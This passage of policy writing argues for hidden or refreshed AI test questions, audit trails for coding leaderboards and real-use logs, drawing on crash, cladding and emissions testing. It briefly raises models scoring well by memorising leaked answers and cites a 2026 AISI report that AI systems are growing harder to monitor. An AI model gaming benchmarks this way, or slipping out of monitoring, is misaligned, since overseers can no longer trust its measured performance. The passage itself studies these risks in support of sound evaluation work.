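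Hidden test questions have few precedents in product safety, because manufacturers usually have a right to know how regulators will judge them. But unexpected tests have exposed weaknesses. When IIHS crashed cars on the side that carmakers had not designed for, it found that some protected drivers much better than passengers. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear difference in saturation between public and private AI benchmarks, but only four of the 60 were private. Their measure also can't distinguish a model that memorised the answers from one that learned the skill. A regulator could publish the topics, the difficulty and the pass mark but use new questions each time. China's monthly updates come close, but they offer little protection if companies write their own questions.

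Ganhotra proposes that every coding leaderboard should publish an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked questions, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. Britain's unpublished fire tests of Class 0 cladding are a good argument for such openness.

Checks against real use have the best record. Fuel records exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions, and studies of fatal crashes led IIHS to its small overlap test. AI services can collect such evidence more easily than cigarette researchers could, because computers can record every use. Bisconti and Galisai want logs to include the model's version, inputs, outputs and actions it took through other software, and they want standards to define which changes trigger a new evaluation. However, companies hold most of these logs, and privacy limits who may read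 them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

Real-use records are especially important for rare failures. A model can answer 1,000 independent test questions without a mistake and still have a failure rate of 0.3%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of passing them all. In a service with ten million conversations a day, the same rate would mean 30,000 daily failures.
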